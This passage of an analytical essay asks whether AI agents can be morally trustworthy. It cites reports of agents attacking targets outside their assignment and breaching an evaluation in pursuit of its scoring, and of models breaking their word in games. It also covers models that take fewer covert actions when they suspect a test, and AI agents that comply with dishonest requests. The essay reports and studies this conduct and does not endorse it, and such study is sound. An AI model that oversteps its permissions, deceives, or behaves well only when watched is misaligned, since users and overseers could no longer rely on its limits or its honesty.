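Researchers can repeat a simulation without endangering outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used simulations to test an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model had attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

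Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, it hadn't reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. A customer who lets an agent cancel one hotel booking relies on it to stay within that permission.

The Hugging Face agents cooperated well. Hundreds of them shared information and worked towards the same end. They may not have needed any commitment to each other, since agents with the same task can help each other without giving anything up. But even perfect loyalty to each other wouldn't have made them trustworthy to OpenAI or harmless to Hugging Face, just as bank robbers may keep every promise they make to each other and still rob banks. According to Step 1 of the four-step argument, moral trustworthiness requires a capacity for strong cooperation, but this doesn't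 imply that the capacity is enough. It also matters whose dependence an agent takes as a reason to act.

It is less clear that the agents betrayed anyone. METR reports no promise by them, and OpenAI was relying on its barriers as well as on the agents. On Hawley's account, the answer depends on whether their role committed them to staying inside the evaluation. On Jones's account, it is enough for betrayal that OpenAI was counting on them to stay inside and that they didn't treat this as a compelling reason to do so. Both accounts assume that the agents could understand what OpenAI expected, which is likely but not certain.

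### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

The bots in the partner-selection game only had to answer a person and choose how much to return. Training had rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing the person it was talking to, and a generous return does that. The agents at work had a difficult goal, and the limits on what they could do obstructed it. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks as well as for being agreeable, and here the two conflicted.

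The results from the games fit this too. Models were mostly honest when honesty helped their score and much less honest when it didn't. The diners' game is a small version of the same conflict, and GPT-5.2 broke its word there nearly every time, even though the game involved no long task or tools.

The difference is also partly due to capability and reporting. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the agents in the incidents were much more capable. Developers and journalists report incidents because something went wrong, and they don't publish investigations of agents that do routine tasks correctly. We can conclude from the incidents that such conduct happens, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

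### From conduct to motive

A model may keep its word because it is committed to doing so, because it is continuing the scene as people in its training text would, or because it has recognised a test of honesty. These explanations predict different changes in its behaviour:

| Why the model keeps its word | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|
| It is committed | Whether it has promised, or someone really depends on it |
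| It imitates people | Whether people in similar texts keep theirs |
| It suspects a test | Whether it thinks anyone is checking |

The models may well be imitating people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human choices in cooperation games, even without instructions to play a particular kind of person. Models' training data probably also includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, which is partly why Li and Shirado didn't tell their models how many rounds there would be. But simple imitation can't explain why Jiang's bots returned far more than people do. They may have copied what people say one should do, or later training may have made them more generous.

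Imitation doesn't rule out commitment, since children also copy adults before they care about keeping promises. It is more useful to ask whether the model still keeps its word when it has no example to copy and something to gain by breaking it.

Asking the model what it expects is not much help in predicting what it will do. In Kumar's experiment, after ten exchanges in which an AI user had returned plenty, both trained copies expected to get about $15 back if they sent everything. Yet one sent about $8.60 and the other $3.70, a difference their forecasts don't explain.

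As with cleaner fish, it is more informative to compare what a model does when it expects an observer with what it does when it doesn't. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that mattered to a task. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert acts fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert acts became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. So some of the improvement may have come from the models behaving well because they thought they were being watched, like the Nora who fears gossip.

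AI models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. The Hugging Face agents were in an evaluation, and METR's account suggests that their interest in the scoring helped cause the attack. A model has a reason to be honest if it thinks its honesty is being tested, but if it thinks only its score matters, it has a reason to find out how the scoring works. Researchers therefore need to know both whether a model suspects a test and what it thinks the test is for.

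A model that behaves equally well in both conditions might be trustworthy, but it might also suspect a test every time or fail to notice the intended difference between the conditions. To rule out that it always suspects a test, researchers have to make a test that looks like real work, which becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests. Observing a model's real work without its knowledge is more realistic, but researchers then can't control which temptations it faces.

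### Comparing AI systems with human cheats

People also behave better when others are watching, and many cheat a little when alone, as the students with the dice did. Affonso mentions a study by Köbis and colleagues that seems to allow a direct comparison of human and AI honesty. In that study, AI agents complied with 79 to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, while human agents complied with 42%.

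Even that comparison is about obedience. An agent that cheats because its employer tells it to may be very loyal to the employer and may never cheat for its own benefit. The students with the dice had no employer and lied, if they lied, for themselves, so neither figure predicts the other.

Rates differ even more between tasks. GPT-5.2 went against 96.7% of its announcements in one game and 15.3% in another, so no single number describes how often it lies. The UK institute's 29.2% is the share of runs in which one model did something serious, in a situation the testers designed to reveal such conduct. The dice estimates are shares of people, most of whom did something trivial. A hundred runs of one model are also more like one person facing the same choice a hundred times than like a hundred people.

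Researchers can give people and models the same task, as Jiang and colleagues did, so that the rates at least measure the same act. But the points were worth money to the human candidates and probably nothing to the bots. To compare how well each resists temptation, researchers would have to find something a model pursues as persistently as people pursue money, then let it choose between that and keeping its word.
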